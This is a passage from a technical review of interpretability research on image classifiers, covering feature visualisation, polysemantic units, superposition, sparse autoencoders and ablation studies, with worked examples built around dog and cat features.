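They first show that a synthesised image can be completely misleading. They took InceptionV1 and added a small classifier whose output E is 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthesised image. They then combined it with an existing unit F, which responds to feathers, and another unit D, which responds to donuts:

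B = max(0, D − kE)

C = max(0, F + kE − k)

A = B + C

Here k is a number larger than any activation of D or F. Suppose k = 100, D = 8 and F = 5. For a photograph, B = max(0, 8 − 100) = 0 and C = max(0, 5 + 100 − 100) = 5, so A has the same activation as the feather unit, F. For a synthesised image, B = 8 and C = max(0, 5 − 100) = 0, so A has the same activation as the donut unit, D. A visualisation of A would therefore show a donut, although A responds to feathers in every photograph that the classifier recognises as a photograph. When Geirhos and colleagues gave all the units in the last layer misleading visualisations in this way, the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

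Another of their methods needs no classifier. In a ResNet-50 network, they added units that stay inactive for ordinary photographs and become active only at the much higher activations that feature visualisation usually reaches. Feature visualisation then produced nearly identical images for all 512 units in one layer, and the network's accuracy didn't change.

These demonstrations show that a unit's behaviour at extreme activations can differ from its behaviour on photographs. They don't show that the images for 4e:55 are misleading, because nobody tampered with InceptionV1 before studying that unit. Geirhos and colleagues therefore looked for signs of such a difference in the unaltered InceptionV1. They chose ten classes at random and synthesised ten images for the final unit of each. At every layer, they measured the similarity between the activations for these images and those for photographs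 of the same class. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes.

In roughly the first two thirds of the network's layers, the activations produced by a synthesised image of a class are no more similar to those produced by a photograph of that class than to those from a photograph of something else. Similarity to photographs of the same class rises in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that the synthesised images don't explain how the network processes photographs.

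The implications for 4e:55 are less clear. The test used images made for final-layer units, because each has a known class, and did not cover hidden units such as 4e:55. Mixed4e is the seventh of InceptionV1's nine main blocks, which is about where the similarity starts to rise, but its inputs come from layers where the similarity is low. The measure also compares all the activations in a layer, so it could show a large difference even if the same few signals drove 4e:55 in both kinds of image. For example, a photograph of a cat may include a sofa or a lawn, while a synthesised image may contain only repeated cat parts. A more direct check would compare the signals that drive 4e:55 in its synthesised cat images with those that drive it in photographs of cats.

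### What a maximum leaves out

Geirhos and colleagues also argue mathematically that one can usually infer little about how a unit responds to other images from the image that activates it most. This does more to weaken the claim that the unlike things a neuron responds to share no feature.

Suppose two units both have an activation of 10 for the best possible cat face and 9 for the best car front. When shown two bright discs beside a dark block, the first has an activation of 0 and the second has 6. Feature visualisation could produce the same images for both units, although only the second responds to the arrangement that cats and cars share.

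The researchers prove a general version of this. Suppose someone knows which images give a unit its highest and lowest activations, and knows both activation values. For neural networks in general, no method of interpreting this information can guarantee a correct prediction of whether a new image's activation will be closer to the highest or the lowest value. A correct prediction is guaranteed only for very simple functions, such as a straight line with a single input.

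One reply is that this is a worst-case result. It proves that almost any unit could have a counterpart with the same extremes and different behaviour in between, but not that training tends to produce such units. Geirhos and colleagues accept this and leave open whether it does. They also discuss an experiment by Borowski and colleagues (2021), in which people saw synthesised images for a unit and had to choose which of two photographs activated it strongly. People did better than chance, so the images carry some information about real units. However, the two photographs came from the extremes of the unit's range, which made the choice easier, and real photographs helped people more than synthesised images did.

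Another reply is that Olah and colleagues normally check synthesised images against real photographs. Geirhos and colleagues also recommend using both. But they say feature visualisation is suitable for exploring a network, not for confirming a claim about it, and the verdict on 4e:55 uses feature visualisation to confirm a claim.

The parts of that verdict depend on synthesised images to different degrees. The claim that the unit fires for cats and cars is fairly safe, because *Feature Visualization* also shows the photographs that activate it most. The claim that eyes, whiskers and shiny surfaces cause the response is plausible but needs to be checked on photographs, for example by covering the whiskers and measuring how far the activation falls. The claim that there is no shared feature has the least support. It is probably right, given how little cat faces, cat legs and car fronts resemble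 one another and how well the terrier and metal filter separated, but Olah and colleagues state it with more certainty than that.

### When several responses belong together

A unit can respond to separate cues without being a mixture of unrelated things. The glossary of *Zoom In* uses "multifaceted" for any feature that responds to several different cases. A multifaceted feature is polysemantic if its cases are unrelated, while the pose-invariant dog-head unit is a "real" multifaceted feature. The distinction depends on what counts as unrelated, which the glossary doesn't define.

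One workable criterion for counting a neuron's meanings is whether later layers must distinguish the cases that activate it. The direction a beagle faces doesn't change its class, so later units can use the activation of the dog-head unit without distinguishing directions. A high activation of 4e:55 could mean a cat or a car, and no ImageNet class covers both, so later layers must use signals from other units to tell them apart. By this criterion, a cat's face and a cat's legs may count as one meaning because both are evidence for the same animal, so 4e:55 would have two meanings rather than three.

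The criterion works only if the things a filter responds to look different from each other. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues also found filters that respond to the wheels of both cars and bicycles. Later layers need to distinguish a car from a bicycle, but a wheel looks much the same on either, so a wheel filter responds to a single cue that the two classes share. The filter for wheels, legs and paws would also be responding to a single cue if it detects something like a support touching the ground, but it is polysemantic if it detects three unrelated shapes.

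The difference affects how researchers can interpret the weights. A positive weight from the dog-head unit to a later unit means that a dog's head, facing either way, is evidence for whatever the later unit detects. A positive weight from 4e:55 could be due to the cats, the cars or both. The ambiguity grows if the later unit also has several meanings. Olah and colleagues point out that a connection between two neurons with five meanings each is effectively 25 connections, which researchers can't consider one at a time.

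## Whether dog information sits in single neurons or in combinations

A network may be able to separate cats from cars even if one of its units responds to both. The car circuit in *Zoom In* is evidence of this for cars and dogs. Layer mixed4c of InceptionV1 has a pure car unit, and only the next layer spreads the car signal over units that respond mainly to dogs.

The network had already separated cars in mixed4c before combining them with dogs one layer later, so the mixing is not left over from features it never separated. Olah and colleagues conclude that polysemantic neurons are "in some sense, deliberate". In their view, superposition lets the network keep the car feature without giving it a unit of its own, which leaves more units for more important tasks.

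The weights show that the car signal goes into the dog units. The signal counts as stored there only if a later layer can recover it, which Olah and colleagues believe happens but did not measure. One could test this by finding the weighted sum of units in the later layer that best reproduces the activation of the mixed4c car unit. If removing that combination made the network worse at recognising cars but not much worse at recognising dogs, the superposition reading would be hard to dispute.

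### Storing a car on four dog units

An invented example shows how the storage could work. Suppose that four units detect a dog's ear, snout, fur and leg, and that each has an activation of 1 when its part is present. A car activates all four at 0.5. Two units in the next layer read the features back:

car read-out = max(0, 0.5 × (ear + snout + fur + leg) − 0.6)

ear read-out = max(0, ear − 0.5)

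| What is in the image | Car read-out | Ear read-out |
|---|---|---|
| A car | 0.4 | 0 |
| A dog's ear | 0 | 0.5 |
| An ear and a snout | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| An ear, a snout and fur | 0.9 | 0.5 |

In the first two rows, a car and an ear produce different outputs, as they should, although no unit in the layer responds only to cars. The scheme fails in the third row because an ear and a snout together produce exactly the same car signal as a car. A dog with three visible parts produces more than twice the car signal that a car does.

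So the scheme works only if few features are active at once. Olah and colleagues give the condition that cars and dogs don't occur together. In the example, the dog features that share the car signal shouldn't occur together either, but the parts of a single dog do. A real network could avoid this problem by spreading the car signal over dog units that seldom fire together, such as units for different breeds or for heads facing in opposite directions. It could also give the car read-out a negative weight from a unit for whole dog heads. A dog standing next to a car need not cause confusion, because each position in the grid has its own activations.

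Spreading the car across more dog units at lower activations also helps. Suppose it activates 100 dog units at 0.1 each, with read-out weights of 0.1. The car still contributes 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 before the threshold of 0.6 is applied, but each dog part now contributes only 0.1, so it takes seven dog parts at once to cause a false alarm instead of two.

### Nearly orthogonal directions

A direction is a list of weights, one for each unit in the layer. The overlap between two directions of length 1 is found by multiplying their two weights for each unit and adding the results. It is 1 if the directions are identical and 0 if they are at right angles (orthogonal). In the example with four units, the car direction overlaps with the direction for each dog part by 0.5, an angle of 60 degrees. With 100 units, the overlap is 0.1 and the angle is 84 degrees.

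A layer with n units has room for only n directions at exact right angles. If small overlaps are acceptable, it has room for vastly more. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, cite a mathematical result called the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which implies that the number of directions can grow as

exp(c · n · ε²)

where ε is the largest overlap allowed and c is a constant. Doubling the number of units therefore squares this number.

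The best-known account of how networks might use this is *Toy Models of Superposition* by Elhage and colleagues (2022). According to Fel and colleagues' summary, its main result is that a network can encode far more features than it has neurons by giving them nearly orthogonal directions, each a combination of neurons. The features must be sparse, meaning each is active only in restricted circumstances. Scherlis and colleagues' formula for capacity has the same condition.

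A small example shows why sparsity matters. Five features can share two dimensions if their directions point to the corners of a regular pentagon, 72 degrees apart. When one feature is fully active, its two neighbours each receive 0.31 and the other two receive −0.81. A threshold of 0.31 removes this interference and leaves the active feature with 0.69. If two features that aren't neighbours are fully active together, each reduces the other to 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, which is below the threshold. The feature between them receives 0.31 + 0.31 = 0.62, which exceeds the threshold, so the read-out misses both active features and detects an inactive one.

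### Single units against random combinations

If features can lie in any direction, a single unit might be no more meaningful than an arbitrary mixture of units. Szegedy and colleagues claimed this in 2013, the year before InceptionV1, and reported that random combinations of high-level units were as easy to interpret as the units themselves.

Zhou, Bau and colleagues tested the claim with Network Dissection. They took the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes, and replaced them with 256 random combinations of those units. The new directions were all at right angles to one another, so the change amounted to a rotation and lost no information. With only two units, one for dog heads (h) and one for wheels (w), a rotation by 45 degrees gives

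r₁ = (h + w)/√2

r₂ = (h − w)/√2

A high r₁ could come from a head or a wheel, so r₁ looks polysemantic, but (r₁ + r₂)/√2 recovers the head signal h exactly. A random rotation of 256 units mixes them much more thoroughly, with each original unit typically having a weight of only about 1/16 in each new unit.

After the rotation, the units matched 80% fewer distinct concepts, and smaller rotations caused smaller drops.

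Rotating the units hardly changed accuracy. In principle it needn't change accuracy at all, because the next layer can undo the rotation by adjusting its weights. To test whether training would find suitable weights, Zhou, Bau and colleagues froze the convolutional layers of an AlexNet trained on Places365 and retrained the layers above them from scratch. The network reached 51.9% accuracy with the original units and 51.7% with the rotated ones.

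This is good evidence against the 2013 claim, because single units in this network match nameable concepts much better than random combinations do. The disagreement may come partly from how people judge a match. Zhou, Bau and colleagues found that the top images for the best head detector among the rotated units looked highly consistent, but that this unit overlapped less with heads across the whole dataset than the best original unit did. Anyone who judged by the top images alone could easily have concluded that the rotation made no difference.

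Single units are probably special because the network replaces negative values with zero separately for each unit. A feature gets its own threshold if it has a unit to itself, but has to share thresholds if it is spread over many units. Zhou, Bau and colleagues found that training with batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's activations, significantly reduced the number of concepts the units matched, although accuracy rose slightly, from about 50.0% to 50.5%. They suspect that the rescaling makes it easier for features to shift from single units to combinations of units.

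However, the experiment doesn't show that dog information sits in single units, because random combinations are a weak comparison. Almost any random mixture of a car direction with 255 others will be a poor car detector, but the right mixture could be better than every single unit. *Zoom In*'s car feature is therefore compatible with the rotation result. A layer can have many units with one clear meaning and still store other features across them.

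The 80% figure also comes from a scene network, which has few dog units. Zhou, Bau and colleagues repeated the rotation ten times on an ImageNet AlexNet and found a significant but smaller drop, which they attributed to that network having fewer interpretable units. Their count treats all of a layer's dog units as one concept, so it wouldn't change if a rotation destroyed all but one of them. The retraining shows that a network can be accurate without nameable units, but not that a network with such units makes no use of them.

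### Unmixing a layer

To find meaningful combinations rather than random ones, researchers now mostly use sparse autoencoders, which rewrite the activations at one position, x, as

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each dᵢ is a direction, fᵢ ≥ 0 is the strength of feature i at that position, and b is a constant. The list of directions is called the dictionary. Training aims for an accurate reconstruction with few active features. It keeps the number of active features low either by penalising their total strength or by keeping only the k strongest.

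When all four dog units have an activation of 0.5, a sparse autoencoder can describe the activations exactly in two ways. One is an ear, a snout, a patch of fur and a leg, each at strength 0.5, for a total strength of 2. The other is a car at strength 1. The penalty is lower for the car, so the autoencoder favours that description, which is correct if the image shows a car and wrong if it shows a blurred dog. Researchers still have to check whether the network uses the description that the autoencoder finds.

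In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton applied the method to the network's first five layers, with dictionaries two to eight times the size of the input. To confirm that the method had found the missing curve detectors, Gorton measured how the new features responded to drawings of curves at many angles and radii. Some responded to curves at the angles that no single unit covered.

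Gorton also used the autoencoder to split units that seemed to respond to more than one thing. One example relevant to dogs is unit 376 of mixed3b, which responds to boundaries and prefers those with fur on one side. The autoencoder appears to divide it into a general boundary detector and a detector for fur boundaries at the same angle. Another unit responds to curves in two very different orientations. It splits mainly into three features, one for each curve and one that still responds to both. Gorton suspected that the double feature was a failure of the method, and trained two more autoencoders with a stronger sparsity penalty. The double feature became weaker and the single-curve features became stronger. This supports the suspicion, but it also shows that the features found depend on a setting the researcher chooses.

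Gorton checked features using photographs from ten levels of activation, from barely active to the maximum. This is more careful than looking only at the top photographs, because it could have revealed a second meaning at moderate activations. But the features are hand-picked examples, and Gorton calls the work a "very early report".

Bozoukov trained autoencoders on the middle layers, including both layers of the car circuit, but doesn't describe a car feature, so an obvious experiment remains undone. If Olah and colleagues are right, an autoencoder trained on mixed4d should find a direction that rises and falls with the pure car unit in mixed4c and has its largest weights on units that mainly detect dogs.

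### Vision transformers

Most work on sparse autoencoders for images now uses vision transformers, including CLIP, which learns from captioned photographs, and DINOv2, which learns from unlabelled photographs. Each layer of a transformer adds its results to a list of numbers for every image patch, called the residual stream. Negative values in this list are not individually set to zero, so a feature is less likely to line up with a single number.

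Fel and colleagues measured how closely concepts line up with single units in DINOv2. They trained a dictionary of 32,000 concepts on a layer with 768 units and scored each concept's direction on a scale where a direction along a single unit gets 1 and a random direction gets about 0.2. The concepts scored only slightly higher than random directions, so nearly all of them are spread over many units.

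The method accounts for some of this contrast with AlexNet. To make the results reproducible, Fel and colleagues required every direction to be an average of real activations. Real activations in a transformer involve most of the units at once, so their averages will too. Under that rule, even if a concept had its own unit, it would be hard to recover a direction that uses only that unit.

The dictionary's directions are also not all nearly orthogonal. Some concepts form clusters with large overlaps, and some pairs point in almost opposite directions, such as white shirts and black shirts. Overlapping concepts are only slightly more likely to be active together (a correlation of 0.28). Fel and colleagues conclude that superposition of sparse, nearly independent features is a useful starting point for describing DINOv2 but is incomplete. They propose that a patch's activations are better described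 as a sum of blends, each of which places the patch among a few typical examples, such as a rabbit among animals or fluffy among textures.

People also find the combinations easier to understand than the units. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared the two in CLIP, DINOv2 and a transformer trained on labelled images. Raters judged whether each item in a random mix of units and combinations was interpretable, without knowing which was which. Both the researchers and 16 people from outside the field rated the combinations higher in every layer.

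Kim and colleagues then asked whether a small set of features could reproduce a model's decisions. They kept only the most important ones in each layer, replaced the others with their median values and measured how much of the score for the correct class survived, averaged over sets of different sizes. They did the same with single units:

| Model | Single units | Features |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer trained on labels | 61.4% | 94.1% |
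| DINOv2 | 42.8% | 85.1% |
| CLIP | 32.4% | 82.3% |

Features have some advantage in this comparison because most are inactive on any given image, so replacing them with a median near zero changes little. Most units, in contrast, are always active to some extent. But randomly chosen features scored only 27% to 30%, barely more than random units, so sparsity alone doesn't explain the gap. Combinations are a better unit of analysis than neurons for these models.

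### Dog features since 2025

Kim and colleagues annotated about 6,600 features by hand, 200 per layer. One feature, in a middle layer of the transformer trained on labels, responds to the foreheads of many different animals. It closely resembles the dog forehead filter that people recognised in AlexNet nearly a decade earlier, but it isn't specific to dogs and involves a combination of units rather than a single one.

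Other recent examples include parts, breeds and looser categories. *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (2026) describes one feature for dogs in general, one for dogs with their tongues out and one for pugs. The first two respond to text as well as images. In *SALVE* (2025), a feature of a vision transformer is specific to English springers. Heat maps show that it depends on the part of the photograph containing the dog, not the lawn behind it, but they don't show whether ears, coat or overall shape matters most. The labelling instructions in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) include a feature named "white and brown dogs" on the basis of nine top photographs. If every furry thing in those photographs was a dog, the name "white and brown fur" would have fitted them equally well.

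*The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (2026) comes closest to addressing the old question of how heads are arranged. It compares two methods of learning features from photographs of ten randomly chosen dog breeds. Both methods produced features that picked out a single breed, but only one produced features whose photographs consistently showed the head in the same position. Whether a network appears to represent pose can therefore depend on the method used.

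Dog parts sometimes appear as separate features, but there doesn't seem to be a count of them, and breeds appear at least as often. One possible reason is that sparsity favours merging whatever occurs together. Suppose a beagle's ear, snout and fur each have their own direction, at right angles to the others, and nearly every beagle photograph contains all three at strength 1. Describing the dog by its parts takes three features with a total strength of 3. A single beagle feature, pointing midway between the three directions, reproduces the same activations with a strength of √3, or 1.73. The autoencoder would then produce a beagle feature even if the network recognised the beagle by its parts.

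Merging should be a greater problem when the autoencoder learns from one summary of the whole image, as many early vision autoencoders did. When it learns from patches, the ear and the snout are mostly in different patches, so combining them helps less. The forehead feature comes from an autoencoder that worked on patches.

Fel and colleagues found that some of the concepts that matter most to DINOv2's classification of rabbits, foxes and cats are active everywhere except on the animal. These concepts disappear when the animal is masked, so they aren't simply background detectors. A heat map of one would make the model appear to rely on grass, although the signal depends on the fox. If DINOv2 has similar concepts for dogs, some of the information about a dog sits in patches that show no part of it.

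### Checking the features

People or models still name most dog features by looking at the photographs that activate them most, a method whose weaknesses were already clear for AlexNet. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, used a stricter test on CLIP and DINOv2. They compared features with attributes that people had marked in photographs of birds and everyday scenes, and allowed several features to represent one attribute together. Their method picks the best-matching feature, then keeps adding whichever feature best covers the remaining cases until the match stops improving.

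Suppose that 100 photographs show floppy ears. Feature A is active in 50 of them and in no others, which gives it a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5. The usual combined score, F₁, is 2 × 1 × 0.5 / 1.5 = 0.67. Feature B is active in another 40 and in 10 photographs without floppy ears. Counting a floppy ear whenever A or B is active finds 90 of the 100 with 10 false alarms, for an F₁ of 0.90, so the pair is a good floppy-ear detector even though neither feature is one alone. Joining features with "or" suits a concept that the autoencoder has divided into cases, such as spaniel ears and beagle ears. It works less well for a concept that requires two things at once, because a feature for ears joined by "or" to a feature for drooping shapes would also respond to pricked ears and willow branches.

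A match can still arise because two things tend to occur together, so Klotz and colleagues also made pairs of images that differ in a single attribute, such as a bird with a plain or a striped belly. They checked whether the matched features switched on when the attribute appeared and off when it was removed. Larger dictionaries matched the annotations better but tended to respond less reliably to the edits, so they recommend dictionaries of moderate size. They found that the existing measures they tested could not reliably distinguish a trained autoencoder from one with random weights.

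Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, found a similar problem using a different test. They had a language model guess a feature's meaning from captions of the image patches that activated it, then use that guess to predict the feature's activations on other images. They scored a feature as more interpretable the better these predictions correlated with its real activations. The scores did not correlate with standard measures of a good dictionary, such as sparsity and the overlap between directions, and those measures did not correlate with one another. An autoencoder that does best on one standard measure may therefore have features that are harder to name than those of other autoencoders.

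The number of dog parts in a transformer is hard to determine because it depends on how the features are extracted. A larger dictionary can divide "dog's ear" into ears of different breeds, and a stronger preference for sparsity can merge the ear with the rest of the head. For a count to be meaningful, researchers would need to report the dictionary size and sparsity setting, and confirm each feature with edited pairs of dog images that differ only in the relevant part, such as floppy versus pricked ears.

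## What happens when neurons or dog parts are removed

A unit can detect dog heads reliably and still have no effect on the label. In an invented example, a photograph of a beagle scores 8 for "beagle", 6 for "English foxhound" and 5 for "tabby cat", and a dog-head unit contributes 2 points to each breed. Without that unit, the scores are 6, 4 and 5. "Beagle" still comes first, and its lead over "English foxhound" is unchanged because both breeds lost 2 points. Its softmax probability falls from 84% to 67%, and its closest rival is now "tabby cat". A researcher who counts only correct labels would therefore see no effect from removing the unit, even though it looks fairly important from the scores.

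Researchers test for such effects using ablation or occlusion. In ablation, they set a unit's output to zero at every position and run the photographs through the network again. In occlusion, they cover part of the photograph and leave the network intact. Ablation can show that the network uses a particular unit without identifying what the unit responds to, while covering the dog's head can show that the network uses the head without identifying which units carry the signal.

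### Nine filters and the other 247

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues removed each of the 256 filters in the last convolutional layer of their main AlexNet in turn. They measured a filter's importance to a class by the average fall in that class's score:

δⱼ = average over the class's images of (s − sⱼ)

Here s is the score with every filter in place and sⱼ is the score without filter j. A filter counted as important if its δⱼ exceeded two standard deviations of the 256 values. On average, nine filters per class met this criterion.

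The number nine means little by itself, because about six of the 256 values would pass if they just followed a bell curve around zero. Removing whole groups of filters at once is more informative. With all filters in place, the average class score was 69.2. Removing the nine or so important filters lowered it by 48.6, and removing all the others lowered it by 28.8.

A few filters therefore matter more to a class than the rest of the layer combined. Their average effect per filter is roughly 46 times as large. But the other 247 also contribute, since the class loses 42% of its score without them. None of them passed the threshold individually, so their contribution must come from many small effects or from filters that can compensate for one another. If a dog-head signal were spread over thirty filters, each with a small effect, all thirty could be in this group.

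The two losses also add up to 77.4, more than the whole score. Unless scores can fall below zero, some of the score must depend on both groups being present.

To find out what the important filters respond to, Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues went back to the answers people had given about each filter's ten strongest responses within a class:

| What people saw | All filters | Important filters |
|---|---|---|
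| A part of the object | 7% | 40% |
| Background | 3% | 4% |
| Something else, such as a piece of a part or several parts together | 10% | 30% |
| No consistent theme | 78% | 18% |

About four of the nine filters track a part that people can name. An earlier version of the paper used average precision instead of people's judgements. It counted a filter if it scored above 30 for some part, and about 60% of filters did.

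The rise from 7% to 40% probably overstates how much more the network relies on nameable parts, because the 7% is a share of all the filters, including those that barely respond to the class. It would be fairer to compare the important filters with others that respond just as strongly to the class but can be removed without harm. Even so, 40% is good evidence that the network doesn't rely entirely on patterns without names, though it falls well short of showing that the network relies only on nameable parts.

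The classes shared few important filters. In total, 105 filters were important to at least one of the 16 kinds of object, so most can have been important to only one or two. Most of the filters important for cats responded to parts of the head, while those important for horses tended to respond to parts of the body, such as the legs.

The PASCAL set has a single class for all dogs, so these results are about telling dogs from cats, cars and other objects. A dog-head filter could be very important for that task but, like the unit in the beagle example, do little to distinguish breeds.

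### Blacking out parts of the dog

The same researchers also removed parts from the photographs. They set every pixel inside the outline of a part, such as a dog's torso, to zero and measured how far the class score fell. They had already subtracted the average image, so zero means the average colour and gives the filters nothing to respond to inside the region. The outline of the missing part remains visible, which could still help the network.

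Blacking out the torso greatly lowered the scores for horses and cows, but lowered those for cats and dogs less. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues offer two explanations. People often photograph their pets close up, which leaves out much of the body, whereas photographs of horses and cows usually show the whole animal. Dogs' bodies also vary a lot with breed and size, while horses' torsos look much alike.

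The averages include only photographs in which the part is visible. If close-ups are the reason, it must be mainly because they gave the network few chances to learn from dogs' torsos during training, or because some test photographs show only a little of the torso. A full-length photograph of a dog from a common, uniform-looking breed could help distinguish the two explanations. If the reason is the variety of dogs' bodies, the torso should be more useful for that breed than for dogs in general. If the reason is close-ups, it should be no more useful than for any other breed that people photograph close up.

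The weak effect for dogs also fits the suspicion that much of the filters' high AP for dog torsos came from predicting the middle of the crop.

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues report that the parts whose removal does the most damage also tend to have the best detectors. Over all 105 parts, the correlation between damage and AP is 0.65. They take this as confirmation that networks learn the parts that help them recognise objects. However, blacking out a large part removes more of the picture, and the correlation between damage and a part's size is even higher, at 0.87. Size and AP are correlated at about 0.7. The standard formula for the correlation that remains after allowing for size gives

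(0.65 − 0.7 × 0.87) / √((1 − 0.7²) × (1 − 0.87²)) ≈ 0.12

Part size seems to account for most of the link between how easily a part is located and how much damage its removal does, since both increase with size. Covering an equal number of pixels of each part would better test whether useful parts get better detectors.

### The Pomeranian and the tennis ball

A few years earlier, Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, used a simpler kind of occlusion that needs no outlined parts. They slid a grey square across a photograph and ran a modified AlexNet at each position. They recorded the probability of the correct class, the most probable label, and the total activation of the unit in the last convolutional layer that had responded most strongly to the uncovered photograph.

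One photograph showed a Pomeranian with a ball, and the strongest unit responded to the dog's face. When the square covered the face, the unit's activation and the probability of "Pomeranian" both dropped. If the square covered the face but left the ball visible, the network's label changed to "tennis ball". For most other positions of the square, the label stayed correct.

The new label makes the result more convincing because it fits what is left in the picture. A grey square is unusual in a photograph and might disrupt the network in some general way, but that would give no reason to expect a fitting label. The square seems to have removed the evidence for a dog and left the evidence for a ball. Any fur still visible wasn't enough to keep "Pomeranian" in first place.

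This still doesn't show that the network depended on the face unit, since covering a face silences every unit that responds to faces. In one of the other two photographs, of a car, the strongest unit responded to text on the bodywork, but the probability of the correct class depended most on a wheel. In the other, which shows several objects, the strongest unit responded to faces, but the probability depended on the dog. Zeiler and Fergus point out that the classifier uses many units, so the most active one need not be the one that most affects the result.

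Three photographs are too few to show how often this happens. *Analysis and Optimization of Convolutional Neural Network Architectures* (2017) reviews such occlusion maps and describes the Pomeranian's as sensible. It describes an Afghan hound's map as more worrying because the network confuses that photograph with "ice lolly".

### Covering the same eye on five dogs

Zeiler and Fergus also asked whether their network treats one dog's left eye as the counterpart of another's, although nothing in its design tells it to match parts between photographs. They picked five dogs facing the camera at random and covered the same part of each face. For each photograph i, they calculated how the activations in a layer changed:

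εᵢ = xᵢ − x̃ᵢ

where xᵢ is the list of activations for the original photograph and x̃ᵢ is the list for the covered one. They then kept only the sign of each change and counted how many signs differed between each pair of dogs. If covering the eye changes four activations by +, 0, − and + for one dog and by +, 0, + and + for another, one sign in four differs, and the score is 0.25. A lower score means that losing the part has a more consistent effect.

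| Covered area | Layer 5 | Layer 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Right eye | 0.067 ± 0.007 | 0.069 ± 0.015 |
| Left eye | 0.069 ± 0.007 | 0.068 ± 0.013 |
| Nose | 0.079 ± 0.017 | 0.069 ± 0.011 |
| Random part of the dog | 0.107 ± 0.017 | 0.073 ± 0.014 |

In layer 5, the last convolutional layer, covering an eye had a clearly more consistent effect than covering a random part of the dog. The result for noses is less certain because its range overlaps with the range for random parts. In layer 7, close to the output, the difference almost disappeared. Zeiler and Fergus suggest that the upper layers may distinguish between breeds, in which case covering an eye would have a different effect for a pug than for a husky.

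They claim only "some degree of correspondence", and five dogs can't support much more than that. Part of the effect may simply come from where the eyes are in the photographs. Layer 5 has 256 units on a 6 × 6 grid, and the list of activations has a separate entry for each unit at each position. In photographs of dogs facing the camera, the left eyes may well fall in similar places, so covering them changes similar entries. Random patches are likely to be more scattered. Covering a patch at the same position in all five photographs, wherever it fell on the dog, would show how much of the consistency comes from position alone.

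### Twenty units for a ski resort

The strongest evidence that a class can depend on a few units comes from a network trained on scenes. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* removed some of the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of VGG16. The researchers tested one class at a time, such as whether an image showed a ski resort, and weighted the results so that guessing would score 50%. They ranked the units on training images and measured the effect of removing them on new images, so chance features of the test images couldn't influence the ranking.

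| Units left in the layer | Accuracy for "ski resort" (guessing: 50%) | Accuracy over all 365 classes (guessing: 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| All but the 20 most important to ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only those 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

A classifier can recognise a ski resort nearly as well with only twenty units, though those units are nearly useless for recognising anything else. Across the 365 classes, removing a class's 20 most important units reduced its accuracy to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points.

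This looks like a much greater concentration than in AlexNet, where the filters outside the important group accounted for 28.8 points of a score of 69.2. The two experiments may differ less than they seem to, because a score can fall a long way without changing a yes-or-no answer, as in the beagle example. The scene results also don't transfer directly to dogs, because few other scenes combine the snow, mountains and trees of a ski resort, whereas a beagle shares nearly all its parts with 119 other breeds.

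### Are selective units important?

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, came to what looks like the opposite conclusion. They gave each unit a selectivity score:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the unit's average activation for its favourite class and μ_rest is its average for all the other classes. A unit that responds to only one class scores 1, and a unit that responds equally to all classes scores 0. Morcos and colleagues then removed units one at a time and measured the damage to the network as a whole.

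Selective units were no more important than the others. In a small network for handwritten digits, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was 0.095. In a network for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it was −0.428, mostly because of the early layers. A 50-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet also showed no advantage for selective units. Morcos and colleagues concluded that selective units may even be harmful, and that studying a network through them "may be misleading", a criticism that would apply to much of the work on dog neurons.

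They add that they measured selectivity for classes, not features, so the result may not extend to units that detect a feature, such as a dog head. If a dog-head unit responded equally to all 120 breeds and to nothing else, its μ_rest would be 119/999 = 0.12 and its selectivity 0.79. The index would therefore rank a perfect dog detector below a unit that responded to only one breed.

The larger problem is that overall accuracy is an average over all classes, so the fewer classes a unit affects, the less its removal can lower that average. Each ImageNet class makes up 0.1% of the test images. If removing a unit made one breed completely unrecognisable and changed nothing else, overall accuracy would fall by only 0.1 points. Removing a less specialised unit might lower accuracy on every class by 1 point. Overall accuracy would then fall by 1 point, and that unit would look ten times as important.

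Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, showed that removing one unit can barely change overall accuracy yet sharply reduce accuracy on particular classes, which explains much of the conflict over whether individual units matter. In an AlexNet trained on scenes, removing a unit that responds to beds reduced overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered accuracy by 23 points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points.

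Like Morcos and colleagues, they found that a unit's selectivity is a poor guide to how much its removal affects overall accuracy. They also found that selectivity is a good guide to the largest loss in any one class. These findings are compatible because removing a unit can sharply reduce accuracy on one class while barely changing overall accuracy.

When a unit is removed, the worst-hit of 365 classes will always show some damage, if only by chance. To control for this, Zhou, Sun and colleagues also removed random combinations of units and picked the worst-hit class in the same way. Removing single units did more damage to individual classes, so picking the worst-hit class doesn't fully explain the effect.

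They also tried to predict which class a unit's removal would harm most, using only how well the unit matched each of about 1,200 labelled concepts. They fitted the prediction on three networks and tested it on two others, where it picked the right class 39% of the time from 365 possibilities. This is relevant to dog neurons because it suggests that we can learn a fair amount about which decisions depend on a unit from what it responds to, at least for scenes.

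### What removing one unit can miss

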